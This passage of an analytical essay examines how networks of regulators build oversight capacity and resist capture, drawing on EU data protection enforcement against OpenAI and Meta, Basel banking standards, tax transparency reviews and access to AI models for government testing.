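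The Garante had meanwhile continued its own ChatGPT case. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. Among other things, it found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach, had not identified a legal basis before training on personal data, and had no system for checking users' ages.

On 18 March 2026 a judge in Rome annulled the decision, ruling only on whether the Garante was entitled to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The EDPB had said in a 2019 opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up its main EU office before a final decision. The Garante accepted this for continuing violations and sent those files to Ireland. It kept the violations it considered finished before February 2024, because the EDPB had described the question as "mainly" about continuing ones. The judge thought "mainly"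 did not exclude the others. She also noted that other authorities investigating OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

No court has therefore examined whether OpenAI broke the law, which ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes as in practice a defeat on the merits. The full title of Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This is a little harsh because the Garante also fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025.

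The authorities almost certainly learned something from each other about chatbots. They now have common questions, a common legal test and a risk guide that Barberà based partly on the taskforce's report. But the Garante lost its biggest case on jurisdiction, which more technical skill would not have prevented. In the judge's view, it also misread a rule that its own network had written down five years earlier. The episode suggests that an authority acting alone can be much faster, since the Garante took ten days to impose its ban while the taskforce took about 13 months to publish preliminary views. The ban was temporary, though, and the taskforce's views covered questions that the Garante itself did not decide until November 2024.

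### What the authorities say they lack

In June 2024 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published a study of how data protection authorities were coping. Its researchers interviewed 70 representatives in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023, according to Riehle (2024), in *GDPR in Practice*. FRA found that the authorities had too little money, too few staff and a growing workload, and called on governments to give them the resources they need. Most of the interviews took place before the authorities had much experience with generative AI.

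The authorities' replies to a European Commission questionnaire in late 2023, which the EDPB compiled, are consistent with this. The vast majority said they did not have enough resources, and 57% said they were not properly equipped to take part in the joint procedures. Agencies that want bigger budgets have reason to report shortages, so it helps to look at staff numbers too.

| Country | Staff in 2020 | Staff expected for 2024 | Growth | Staff working on EU cooperation |
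|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (most authorities) | 912 | 1,095 | 20% | 24 |
| Poland | 254 | 344 | 35% | 17 |
| France | 225 | 298 | 32% | 13 |
| Ireland | 145 | 260 | 79% | 200 |
| Netherlands | 184 | 260 | 41% | 45 |
| Italy | 134 | 178 | 33% | 8 |
| Sweden | 89 | 140 | 57% | 6 |

These authorities have grown a lot, and most are far larger than the EU AI Office's safety unit, but they complain that their tasks have grown faster. All of them enforce other laws besides the GDPR, and in 2023 several didn't know whether they would also have to enforce the AI Act. Ireland stands out because so many technology companies have their EU headquarters there. By contrast, Greece, Croatia and the Czech Republic each counted one person working on cooperation. The Croatian authority still proposed the guide to language models, so a small authority can sometimes get a lot out of a network.

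The EDPB's secretariat had 47 staff in 2025, including those who support it from within the EDPS, and the EDPB's budget was €8.8 million. The secretariat's head, Isabelle Vereecken, said she would advise her 2018 self to start with bigger staff requests. She secured more posts for 2026.

### Did cooperation save time?

The one-stop shop should save a lot of work on large companies' services, because one investigation replaces up to 30. Before OpenAI's Irish office qualified it for the one-stop shop, several authorities were questioning the company about the same product. The authorities also finish far more joint cases than they used to, with 572 final decisions under the one-stop shop in 2025, compared with about 180 a year between May 2018 and November 2023 (990 in total). These totals don't show how much work each decision took, because cases range from advertising that tracks people across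 Europe to hairdressers who demanded a phone number for a walk-in haircut.

The staff time that cooperation takes is easier to see than its benefits. A dispute that goes to the EDPB occupies an average of 3.5 full-time people in its secretariat for three months, and an urgent one occupies 6.5 people for a month. The 11 binding decisions up to 2023 therefore took about nine person-years of work, not counting the national authorities' time.

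The secretariat also organised over 500 meetings in 2025. If 15 authorities sent one person to each, and each person spent four hours on it, including preparation, that would come to 30,000 hours a year, or about 18 full-time jobs. The eleven largest authorities have more than 3,000 staff between them, so meetings take up a small share of staff time overall. They are a much heavier burden for small authorities. Liechtenstein's authority received 526 draft decisions from other authorities up to November 2023, nearly two a week, and had half a post for all its cooperation work, so it presumably let most of them through after a quick look.

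The biggest cases have the longest delays. Privacy campaigners complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The Irish authority issued its final decisions at the end of 2022, after the EDPB settled a dispute about them, and Meta's court challenges to the EDPB's decisions were still going on in 2025. The Irish authority told the Commission in a questionnaire that it took five and a half months on average to close a complaint, but the Facebook and Instagram complaints took 55 months. This is partly because of its workload, as it wrote 382 of the first 1,436 draft decisions, more than a quarter. Critics also accuse it of being soft on companies based in Ireland.

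The authorities' experience of these delays led to a change in the law. In October 2022 the EDPB sent the Commission a "wish list" of differences between national procedures that it wanted the EU to remove. The Commission proposed a regulation in July 2023, and the EU adopted it in late 2025. From April 2027 a lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate a cross-border case, with up to 12 more for complex ones. Simple cases will have a lighter procedure and a 12-month limit.

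The authorities could only have learned what to put on the wish list by working together, because no single one could know how its procedure clashed with those of 29 others. However, the regulation was adopted more than three years after the list, and it doesn't provide any investigators. If a lead authority is short of staff, the deadlines may lead to faster decisions based on less thorough investigations.

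## Do networks make rules converge, and does that build capacity?

The EU's data protection authorities all apply the same regulation but differ enormously in staff, so identical rules don't give agencies equal capacity. Even so, studies of networks often measure success by how many countries have adopted a common rule, partly because laws are public and easy to count.

Rules can converge as texts, in practice or in their results, and each needs its own evidence. Insider trading, which means dealing in shares using confidential information, is an example. Texts converge when two countries ban it in similar words, which a researcher can show by comparing the laws. Practice converges when investigators in both countries take on similar cases, ask for similar records and reach similar verdicts. Showing this requires reading case files, or at least comparing the number of investigations with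 the number of suspicious trades. Results converge when insiders find it equally hard to profit in both places. Share prices before takeovers offer some evidence, but other things also move them.

Oversight capacity shows mainly in what regulators do in practice, because a parliament can pass a law without that capacity and a market can have few violations for reasons unrelated to the regulator.

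### Do network members adopt rules sooner?

*Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (Bach and Newman, 2010) examines the adoption and enforcement of insider trading rules separately, using data from 116 countries between 1977 and 2006. Countries whose regulators had direct ties to powerful foreign regulators were more likely to adopt the rules. Members of IOSCO were more likely to enforce them afterwards. The IOSCO memorandum can't explain much of this because it dates from 2002, near the end of the period studied.

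The link with enforcement is more relevant to capacity, since a country that enforces a rule has done more than copy it. But other forces may explain that link. *The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2010) attributes both adoption and enforcement to competition for foreign investment and to electoral rules that make it easier for voters to punish a government for a weak economy. A government that wants to attract investors also has a good reason to send its regulator to IOSCO, so membership may partly be a proxy for wanting investment.

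*The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2011) examined the Committee of European Securities Regulators, which brought together 29 national regulators from 2001. The committee wrote voluntary standards, and its review panel scored each country's adoption of every item as full, partial or absent. By 2010 some countries had adopted nearly everything, including Britain, whose existing rules were already close to the standards, and Greece, whose rules were not. Many others had adopted the standards selectively or in part. Austria and Iceland had adopted only the least demanding document, a set of guidelines on investment funds.

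Maggetti and Gilardi then measured how central each regulator was. For every pair, they added up the years both had sat on each board, permanent group or working group, so a pair that shared one group for three years and another for one year had a tie of four. They compared these ties with the adoption of a 2003 standard on enforcing accounting rules. The regulators that were more central up to 2006 had adopted more of the standard by then, but most of the others had caught up by 2010. Being central therefore seems to have affected how fast a country adopted the standard more than how much of it was eventually adopted.

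The link between centrality and adoption is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Regulators were more central if their countries had been in the EU longer or, among newer members, had large financial industries. The adoption model controls for the number of domestic bodies involved in enforcement, but not for either of these factors. A country with a lot at stake may send people to more working groups and also change its rules faster. Maggetti and Gilardi chose this network because it was strong and unusually open, so they expect their results to be close to the most that European networks achieve. They also treat adoption as only a minimal test of whether a network works.

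### Did the network change them, or did reformers join first?

Bach and Newman (2014), in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, point out that the question of who joins a network logically comes before what the network does. Suppose 20 countries are deciding whether to join a network, and ten have already decided to tighten their laws. Eight of those ten join, along with two of the others. A few years later, eight of the ten members have a new law, compared with two of the ten non-members. The network appears to have quadrupled adoption, even though it didn't change any country's decision.

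Researchers can reduce this problem if something other than a wish to reform determines whether or when a country joins. Silvers's work on the IOSCO memorandum used admission dates that were partly accidental. Researchers could also use geography, since a bank supervisor in the Caribbean will probably join the Caribbean supervisors' group whatever she thinks of any particular rule.

Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*, studied how the international standard Basel II spread to countries that had no part in writing it. The Basel Committee agreed on the standard in 2004 to set how much capital banks must hold against their risks. Its ten main parts range from fixed weights for different kinds of loan to permission for banks to use their own risk models. Jones and Zeitz counted how many parts each country had adopted and recorded which countries belonged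 to the same supervisors' networks, 12 in all, most of them regional. For each country, they calculated the average adoption among its fellow members a year earlier.

In 2008, among 96 countries outside the Basel Committee, a country whose network peers had adopted one more part of the Basel standards on average had itself adopted about 1.1 more. The model controlled for region, financial sector depth, corruption and IMF agreements, among other things. Jones and Zeitz also tested whether countries followed their main trading partners and found no reliable link, so general openness to the world economy doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Network peers may still have shared circumstances that the model missed.

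By 2013 the Basel Committee had admitted many of the larger emerging economies, leaving 65 mostly smaller economies in the comparison. The link with network peers was no longer statistically significant in the main model, but it was still significant in alternative models that used a different set of countries. If networks mostly taught the weakest agencies, one would expect a clearer effect in this group.

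Even a firm link would not show that supervisors had learned anything. Jones and Zeitz think supervisors may have learned from their peers or simply emulated them, and note that a regulator who follows recognised practice is harder to blame after a crisis. *The diffusion of financial supervisory governance ideas* (2014) examines the related question of how ideas about the best way to organise financial supervision spread across 83 countries and jurisdictions from the 1980s to 2007. It finds that banking crises and certain peer groups can push countries towards ideas that others heavily promote, though heavy promotion does not show that an idea works well.

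### What counting Basel rules misses

Basel II is a good test of whether regulators who adopt a rule have the capacity to apply it, because it is so hard to implement. The first Basel standard was about 30 pages long, the second more than 300 and the third more than 600. A supervisor who lets a bank use its own risk model has to understand the model and be able to withdraw permission if it is bad. In a Financial Stability Board survey, supervisors from emerging and developing countries named a shortage of skilled staff as the biggest obstacle to applying the second and third standards.

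Governments have reasons to adopt such rules anyway. In January 2016, three days after international sanctions on Iran ended, its central bank governor said he would move quickly to adopt the latest banking standards, which would reassure foreign partners about Iran's banks. Politicians in Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya have promoted the standards as part of plans to turn their countries into financial centres, according to Making Finance Work for Africa's *Basel standards and developing countries*. A policy brief published by the Global Solutions Initiative argues that concerns about reputation and competition lead regulators to adopt standards even when they don't suit local conditions. Scholars use the term "mock compliance" for adopting a rule and then not enforcing it.

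Poorer countries adopted the Basel II banking rules selectively, rather than simply taking on rules they couldn't run. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) uses a survey of 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee. By 2015, 71 had adopted at least one part of Basel II, but the average was only 3.5 parts out of ten. Most chose the simpler methods. Only 19 let banks use their own models, and 17 of those had also adopted the part that strengthens supervision, which several experts consider a precondition for using such models.

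Ethiopia kept the first Basel standard because it lacked staff and money. Belize reported that it was not adopting Basel II because the IMF had directly advised against it. Kenya took the standard approach, left out the advanced models and wrote liquidity rules that are simpler than the international ones but arguably fit its banks better. Such choices suggest that the regulators knew their own limits, which is part of capacity, but countries that make them score lower on a count of adopted parts. Bolivia reported adopting all ten parts in 2015, so it would score higher than Kenya whether or not it supervises its banks better.

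The World Bank found that some small or poorer countries had not thought through the options and ended up with rules too complex for their financial systems. The survey can't show how common this was, because regulators chose whether to answer and reported their own progress. Jones and Zeitz draw no conclusions about whether banks or supervisors followed the rules.

Countries can also converge on a mistake. Basel II cut capital requirements for some of the largest banks in member countries by close to 30%, mainly because the banks' own models made their assets look safer. The 2008 crisis made those models much less popular, and the number of surveyed countries that allow them has not grown since 2010. A regulator that declined to adopt them for lack of staff may have done better than one that adopted all of Basel II.

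### Tax offices that can answer questions but rarely ask them

Reviews of tax transparency come closer than those in banking to grading what authorities do as well as what is in their rules. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which the OECD hosts, reviews whether tax offices can give each other information on request, such as who really owns a company. Reviewers look first at the law and then at how it works in practice. Since 2016 they have fully reviewed 135 jurisdictions and rated 91% "compliant" or "largely compliant", 6% partially compliant and 3% non-compliant, according to the OECD's *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026).

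The forum is fairly careful to distinguish between having a law and applying it. Benin, Cabo Verde and Palau had answered or sent so few requests that their latest reviews covered only their laws, as Antigua News Room's *Antigua and Barbuda Rated ‘Largely Compliant’* reports. The forum also follows up on its recommendations. OECD's *Enhanced monitoring report on the implementation of the standard on transparency* (2026) counts 17 recommendations to ten jurisdictions on which there had been no material progress after more than three years. For this monitoring, 53 members sent over 800 comments on their dealings with the jurisdictions concerned. The comments come from the offices that use the replies, so they are much better evidence of practice than a list of laws.

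But a good rating mostly shows that a country can answer other countries' requests for information, whereas it has to send requests itself to raise its own revenue. An auditor can only write a useful request if she already suspects something and knows which foreign company or bank to ask about. In 2021 four countries sent 92% of all African requests, according to Austaxpolicy's *African countries making good strides on tax transparency*. African requests rose to 1,756 in 2024, nearly twice the number in 2023, and 23 countries sent some, according to Seychelles Revenue Commission's *African countries continued to strengthen domestic resource mobilisation through enhanced tax transparency*. This is progress, although at least 16 of the forum's 39 African members sent none.

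The revenue gains are harder to assess. African countries identified €417 million in extra revenue in 2025 through information exchange and related voluntary disclosures, according to the OECD's *Continued progress on transparency and exchange of information for tax purposes* (2026). That is the programme's own figure, and tax offices may not collect all of it. Some taxpayers probably made disclosures because they feared being found out, which would be a result of the common rules rather than of auditors' skill.

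The OECD also leads a framework to curb companies' shifting of profits to low-tax countries. One of its minimum standards covers tax rulings, in which a tax office tells a company in advance how it will tax it. Members have to send certain rulings to the other countries affected. In the latest peer review, 113 jurisdictions were fully in line with the standard and the other 26 received 46 recommendations, according to Transfer Pricing News' *OECD publishes peer review reports on harmful tax practices*. The recommendations concern finding and sending the rulings, so a country could be fully in line even if its tax office never read the rulings it received from abroad.

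### Africa's case for a UN tax convention

African governments also object to how these rules came about. In 2024 the UN General Assembly approved a resolution, tabled by Nigeria for the African states, that set the terms for negotiating a tax convention, according to *A turning point for global tax justice* (2025) by the campaign group CESR. The talks also cover two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes.

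At the August 2026 session in New York, OECD countries wanted the text to recognise existing frameworks, including the Global Forum's work. African countries strongly rejected this. Kenya's reason, according to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), was that many UN members were not present when others developed those rules. Many OECD countries also want binding arbitration among the options for settling disputes, but the African states oppose even the option because they fear for their sovereignty over tax.

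Some critics add that the existing system works poorly for Africa. The Global Alliance for Tax Justice's *EOI in Africa* calls information exchange a safeguard that, as designed, functions only partially there, and notes that 24 African countries have joined the main multilateral convention on it. Part of the problem is a lack of capacity, which a new treaty would not fix. But Kenya's objection would stand even if the old rules were excellent. It also has a practical side, because governments that had no say in a rule have less reason to assign scarce auditors to enforce it.

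The sixth of nine planned sessions of the UN tax treaty talks opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. Three more will follow in 2027, and the final texts are due at the General Assembly that September, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). The United States left the talks in February 2025. The August session moved the drafting forward but did not settle who may tax what or how much authority the OECD keeps, according to *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (Africa Confidential, 2026).

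### Data protection laws without much enforcement

Many countries outside the EU have passed data protection laws on the European model. Brazil passed one in 2018 that closely resembles the GDPR. It took effect in 2020, and the regulator could impose fines from August 2021, but it issued its first in July 2023, against a small telemarketing company. In 2013 South Africa passed a law based on earlier European rules, but companies had until July 2021 to comply, and its regulator also issued its first fine in July 2023. A researcher counting laws would have included South Africa for nearly ten years before that fine.

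First fines are a crude measure, since a regulator can change a company's behaviour with a warning, and both countries needed time to set up an authority. But they give some idea of the delay that Malawi's new data protection authority may face.

### What a common text saves

Common rules can still help an agency build capacity. Jones and Zeitz note that international standards give regulators "off-the-rack guidance", which helps because designing rules from scratch is daunting and costly. Agencies can also reuse work that others have based on the same rules. A Croatian official can use a French decision on the GDPR directly, because both authorities apply the same article. If the laws differed, she would have to check at every step whether the reasoning still held. A common text also makes a shared test cheaper to adapt, so a smaller network can save money by sharing one.

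Common rules also make it easier for regulators to talk to foreign colleagues. Vietnam's regulators wanted Basel II partly to have a "common language" with the home supervisors of foreign banks entering the country. In the UN tax talks, the officials leading work on the disputes protocol argued that detailed procedures may help countries with few tax treaties and little experience of disputes. Other delegates replied that so much detail could make the protocol too complex.

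These savings depend on each agency having someone who can use what others have written, and on agencies interpreting the text in the same way. The Irish and Hamburg authorities interpreted it differently when they considered Meta's AI training. Nobody has measured the overall gain well. The OECD describes structured evidence on the effects of international organisations' rule-making, including on administrative capacity, as "scant".

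Agencies also want different things from networks. Wang's *Domestic regulatory reform and transgovernmental networks* (2021) compares how Brazil and China took part in international cooperation on competition law. Brazil's regulators mainly needed legitimacy, so they joined multilateral networks, which helped them go from following rules to promoting them. China's regulators mainly needed expertise, so they sought technical help from individual foreign agencies. Wang argues that this approach slowed China's move to promoting rules, even where China agreed with the established powers.

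If Wang is right, a network's most active members may not be the ones that learn the most. The Chinese agencies could have gained more skill from their bilateral ties than Brazil's did from meetings, while looking less engaged. This is a guess, because Wang explains how active the two countries became, not how well they handle cases. It also may not apply to small countries, since a powerful foreign agency has more reason to train officials from China than from Malawi.

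### Can a country apply its AI rules?

A better way to compare AI oversight is to choose one duty, such as the rules for software that sorts job applications, and look at what each authority has done to apply it. Counting adopted texts is useless for this within the EU, because the AI Act applies in every member state whether or not anyone there can enforce it. Elsewhere, a law modelled on the Act doesn't show whether anyone can apply it.

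| Step | What a text can show | What would show that the authority can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A law names the authority | Particular staff spend their working time on these systems |
| Information | The authority may demand documents | It has obtained a provider's file and noticed what was missing |
| Judgement | Guidance describes a method | Inspectors who work separately on the same file reach the same verdict for the same reasons |
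| Decision | The law allows orders and fines | The provider has changed the system, or a court has upheld the order |

A new authority will have little to show in the last column at first, and a small one may never have many cases. Judging such an authority on its progress after three years would be fairer than ranking it against Ireland or Germany. It should also get credit for relying on another country's test or decision if its own staff can explain to a provider, and if necessary to a judge, why the result applies.

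Government AI testing bodies are developing common test methods together, which would make verdicts easier to compare across countries. But two authorities that use the same flawed test can agree and both be wrong. Exercises that compare inspectors' verdicts should therefore include some files with faults known to the organisers, to measure whether inspectors find the faults as well as whether they agree.

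## Who can capture a network of regulators?

Two authorities may reach the same wrong verdict because the same companies have persuaded both. Critics often call this regulatory capture, but they use the term loosely, since almost every rule benefits somebody.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture strictly. Regulation is captured when an industry, through its "intent and action", repeatedly steers it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest was, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests. They also have to show that the industry pushed for the change on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

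Much of the evidence cited for regulatory capture does not prove it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created a new federal railway commission, because the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter expected them to.

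Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

Their definition focuses on industries, though they accept that other interests, such as labour unions, can distort regulation too. A network can also come to serve its most powerful member or its main funder, so the definition needs to be broadened to cover networks.

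### Four routes

Lobbying is the most visible route to capture. Companies meet officials, answer consultations and ask legislators to pressure an agency. Lobbying is legal and often useful, since companies have information that regulators need.

Regulators' need for information is a second route to capture. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes how companies can overwhelm a regulator with complex material or share only the evidence that suits them. A regulator who can't check the material ends up basing her decisions on the industry's data alone, even if nobody has lied to her.

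A third way to capture regulators is through their outlook and careers. Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. In one experiment he cites, members of the Swiss military trusted people from their own randomly assigned platoon more than they trusted others. In another, people who received an essentially random "star" rating got better offers in a bargaining game.

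Careers strengthen these ties. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Auditors trained by tax programmes leave for the companies they used to audit. Kwak describes a visit to a large financial firm by staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the firm's usual regulator.

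Kwak admits that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because people hold their beliefs for several reasons. But regulators' networks depend on the same three influences as cultural capture. An inspector learns from a foreign colleague because she trusts him as a fellow regulator, respects his experience and has got to know him over several meetings. If he has absorbed the industry's view of what is reasonable, she may adopt that view while learning his interviewing technique.

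The last route is dominance by a strong member or funder, which may involve no company at all. African governments complain of this kind of dominance in the OECD's part in writing tax rules. Dominance need not harm the public. When the SEC asked foreign regulators to obtain new legal powers, it served its own interest, but the powers also helped those regulators pursue fraud at home. Dominance does mean, though, that weaker members may have little chance to stop a bad idea.

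### Did the banks capture the Basel Committee?

Researchers have argued most about whether the Basel Committee was captured. When the committee set out to replace its first standard, it published its goals for the new rules, which were to at least maintain the overall level of capital in the banking system, treat banks more equally and cover more kinds of risk. These goals provide the measure of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

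Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, argues that Basel II missed all three because large international banks gained access to the rule-making first. He traces the rules through drafts, lobbying papers, press reports and interviews. The main lobby was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents large banks. A former chairman of the Basel Committee had co-founded it, and its managing director, Charles Dallara, was a close friend of William McDonough, who chaired the committee for most of the work on Basel II.

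The most valuable change let large banks use their own models to estimate credit risk. The IIF began asking for this in 1997. The following year Bank of England economists reported "significant hurdles" to it, and a study by two Federal Reserve economists found the big American banks' rating systems less advanced than people had assumed. The committee's first draft, in 1999, covered the idea in a few paragraphs. By mid-2000 every member had accepted it, and the 2001 draft set it out in detail. Smaller banks noticed only then, and an official of one of their American associations recalled that the approach was "already set in stone".

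Trial calculations suggested that American banks using their own models would need 15.5% less capital on average. A later international study found that capital requirements would fall by up to 26.7% for such banks and rise by 1.7% for those using the standard method. The committee also dropped a proposed charge for the risks of credit derivatives after the derivatives industry objected. It cut large banks' risk weight for the safest-rated slices of repackaged loans from 20% to 7%. A former member told Lall that "we were convinced by the industry" that credit derivatives needed less capital.

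This evidence is strong on the shift in policy and on the industry's effort to bring it about, but weaker on whether that effort caused the shift. Supervisors may have changed their minds because they found the industry's argument convincing, as many people outside the banks did before 2008. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve studies make that explanation less plausible, since the committee had good reasons to doubt the argument. Lall also concentrates on provisions where the banks did well, so his cases can't show how often they failed.

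Kevin Young, another political scientist, reached a more cautious conclusion about the same negotiations. In *Transnational regulatory capture*, Young (2012) used archives and interviews with participants. He agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but finds that access did not always bring influence, and that influence sometimes made the rules stricter. In his thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, Young (2010) examined lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. He found that conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded, and that no single condition was enough to bring influence.

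Young's findings refute the idea that access amounts to control, but they don't show that the public benefited. A lobby could lose most of its campaigns and still win the one worth billions. Stricter rules are also compatible with capture, because established companies sometimes want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

The two accounts are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. If lobbying works best when other businesses don't resist, the large banks' early start mattered because the small banks, which had the most reason to object, were not yet involved.

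In *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) coded the positions that British, American, German, French and Japanese regulators took on the issues in Basel II and III. The Basel Committee publishes no minutes, so they used leaked national positions reported by the trade journal Risk.net, along with other records. If a country's largest banks opposed a proposal, its regulator was 30% more likely to oppose it too. The views of smaller banks had no effect, even where those banks together held more of the market.

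That last finding counts against the innocent explanation that regulators were protecting their national economies, as does the finding that regulators who had worked at large banks drove the effect. But people with such careers may understand the large banks' objections better, and Haselmann and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the explanations. They code 11 of 30 issues as diluted or delayed, so most proposals came through intact.

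Lall calls Basel III, written after the 2008 crisis, another failure because the committee postponed or softened several proposals. Yet it raised the minimum ratio for banks' highest-quality capital from 2% to 7%, counting a new buffer, and tightened the definition of capital. In a dissertation, Commain (2022) asks why the reform made important concessions to financial firms but also introduced demanding tools that they had strongly opposed.

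By the strict standard, the evidence supports weak capture on particular provisions, above all those on banks' use of their own models. Whether capture was ever strong depends on what Basel II is compared with. It was laxer for the largest banks than the rules it replaced, but probably still better than no capital rules.

### Was Ireland soft on technology companies?

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads European cases against companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. The campaign group noyb calls it "notoriously pro-business". The best evidence that it has been lenient comes from other members of its network, who could see its draft decisions.

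The Irish authority originally proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, according to the legal blog InfoBytes. Other authorities objected, and the final fine, in 2021, was €225 million. The Irish authority first suggested a fine of €28 million to €36 million for Facebook and one starting at €23 million for Instagram. *Data Protection Commission increases Meta fines to €390m after European ruling* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that these fines came to €390 million in total after the EDPB stepped in. Part of that increase was for an extra breach that the EDPB told the Irish authority to add. In a case about sending Europeans' data to the United States, the EDPB ordered the Irish authority to amend its draft and impose a fine, according to *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook*, a notice from Moldova's regulator, the NCPDP. The Irish authority then fined Meta €1.2 billion,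 the largest GDPR fine up to then.

The accusation grew louder in September 2025, when the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney as one of three commissioners. She had spent six years in public policy jobs at Meta. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that the selection panel had no technical experts and included a lawyer who might have a conflict of interest, according to The Irish Times' *ICCL submits complaint to European Commission over appointment of Niamh Sweeney* (2025). A spokesperson said the Commission had no power over such appointments, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025). The disputed draft fines all predate her appointment, so it cannot explain them.

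Sweeney has replied that she and her colleagues agreed on her first day that she would stay out of decisions on Meta and Stripe, her former employers. In *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*, Bracy (2026) describes the arrangement as linked to the years Sweeney worked at those companies, which for Meta ended in 2021. If it covers only matters from those years, she could take part in decisions about Meta's AI training.

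The authority's other defence is its record. It has imposed more than €4 billion in fines, including €530 million in 2025 against TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China, according to the Data Protection Commission (2026). It has collected only about €20 million, or 0.5% of the total. Irish courts must confirm a fine before the authority can collect it, and 13 of its 15 completed large investigations were in litigation. Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the High Court rejected Meta's attempt to stop a draft decision with fines of up to €430 million. Sweeney also argues that forcing a company to change its product does more good than a fine.

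The low collection rate is therefore poor evidence that the authority was lenient. The draft fines do show that its judgement was repeatedly more lenient than its peers', but they don't show why. An authority that expects to defend every sentence of its decisions in court may propose lower fines, and a government that wants technology companies to stay may choose cautious regulators without any company asking. Under the strict definition of capture, the companies must have played a part in this leniency, and the public record doesn't establish that they did.

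### What AI companies control

AI regulators depend on industry for both expertise and access to models. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release, but it has no legal power to make companies hand them over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill.

In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. The pressure came from the developers' home government, so even willing companies can't guarantee access.

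An institute that relies on companies' goodwill for access has a reason not to annoy them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but companies generally want to hear about those. A finding that a company should delay a profitable model would be a better test of independence. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand access and fine a company that refuses, but it still needs staff who can tell whether the company's answers are complete.

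von Knebel argues that the knowledge needed to govern the most advanced AI sits almost entirely inside the companies, and that regulators short of staff and money depend on them most. Most of the brief's examples of capture come from other industries. Boeing, for instance, won the right to certify much of its own work before the 737 MAX crashes. They show how dependence can go wrong, but they don't measure how far it has gone in AI.

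The brief's main AI example is the expert group that advised the EU on ethics guidelines. Four of its 52 members were ethicists, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". The group removed "red lines" against autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. This meets part of the strict standard, since it shows a shift and who took part. It doesn't show that the companies achieved much in the end, because the EU later adopted a binding law with a list of banned practices.

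Companies also attend some meetings of the networks that bring AI testing bodies together. This may be the easiest way for officials to learn about a new model, but it also gives companies early information about regulators' plans. Lall (2014) thinks such information was decisive in Basel, and stresses in *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance* that access to officials' informal social networks helps determine who moves first. A company that knows which test the members are likely to adopt can offer them a draft before anyone else has started.

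### Can a network dilute capture?

A company that wants to mislead ten regulators has to tell them all the same story if they compare its answers, because they can ask about any differences. The European taskforce on ChatGPT made such comparisons easier by writing a common set of questions for OpenAI.

Theory offers some support for spreading power among several regulators. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter review a model by two economists in which dividing information between regulators makes it more expensive for a company to collude with them. They contrast it with the political scientist Nolan McCarty's analysis of complex industries, where regulators lack expertise. Splitting a few experts between several agencies could leave each agency more dependent on the industry. A network can in principle avoid this by pooling its members' knowledge while each keeps its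 own powers.

Whether companies can capture a network of regulators depends on how it makes decisions. Suppose a network has ten members and companies have a 20% chance of capturing each one, independently of the others.

| How the network works | What capture requires | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every member must agree to a new rule | At least one captured member, who can block it | 89% |
| A majority decides | At least six captured members | 0.6% |
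| All members adopt one member's method | A captured teacher | 20% |

The Basel Committee decides unanimously, which gives the regulator closest to its banks a veto. Haselmann and colleagues found that proposals were more likely to be diluted when they would hurt one country's largest banks more than another's. The EDPB can outvote a member, as it did in the Irish cases. A network that only teaches doesn't vote, so its members run less risk of capture than under unanimity, but a biased teacher would pass the bias on to all of them.

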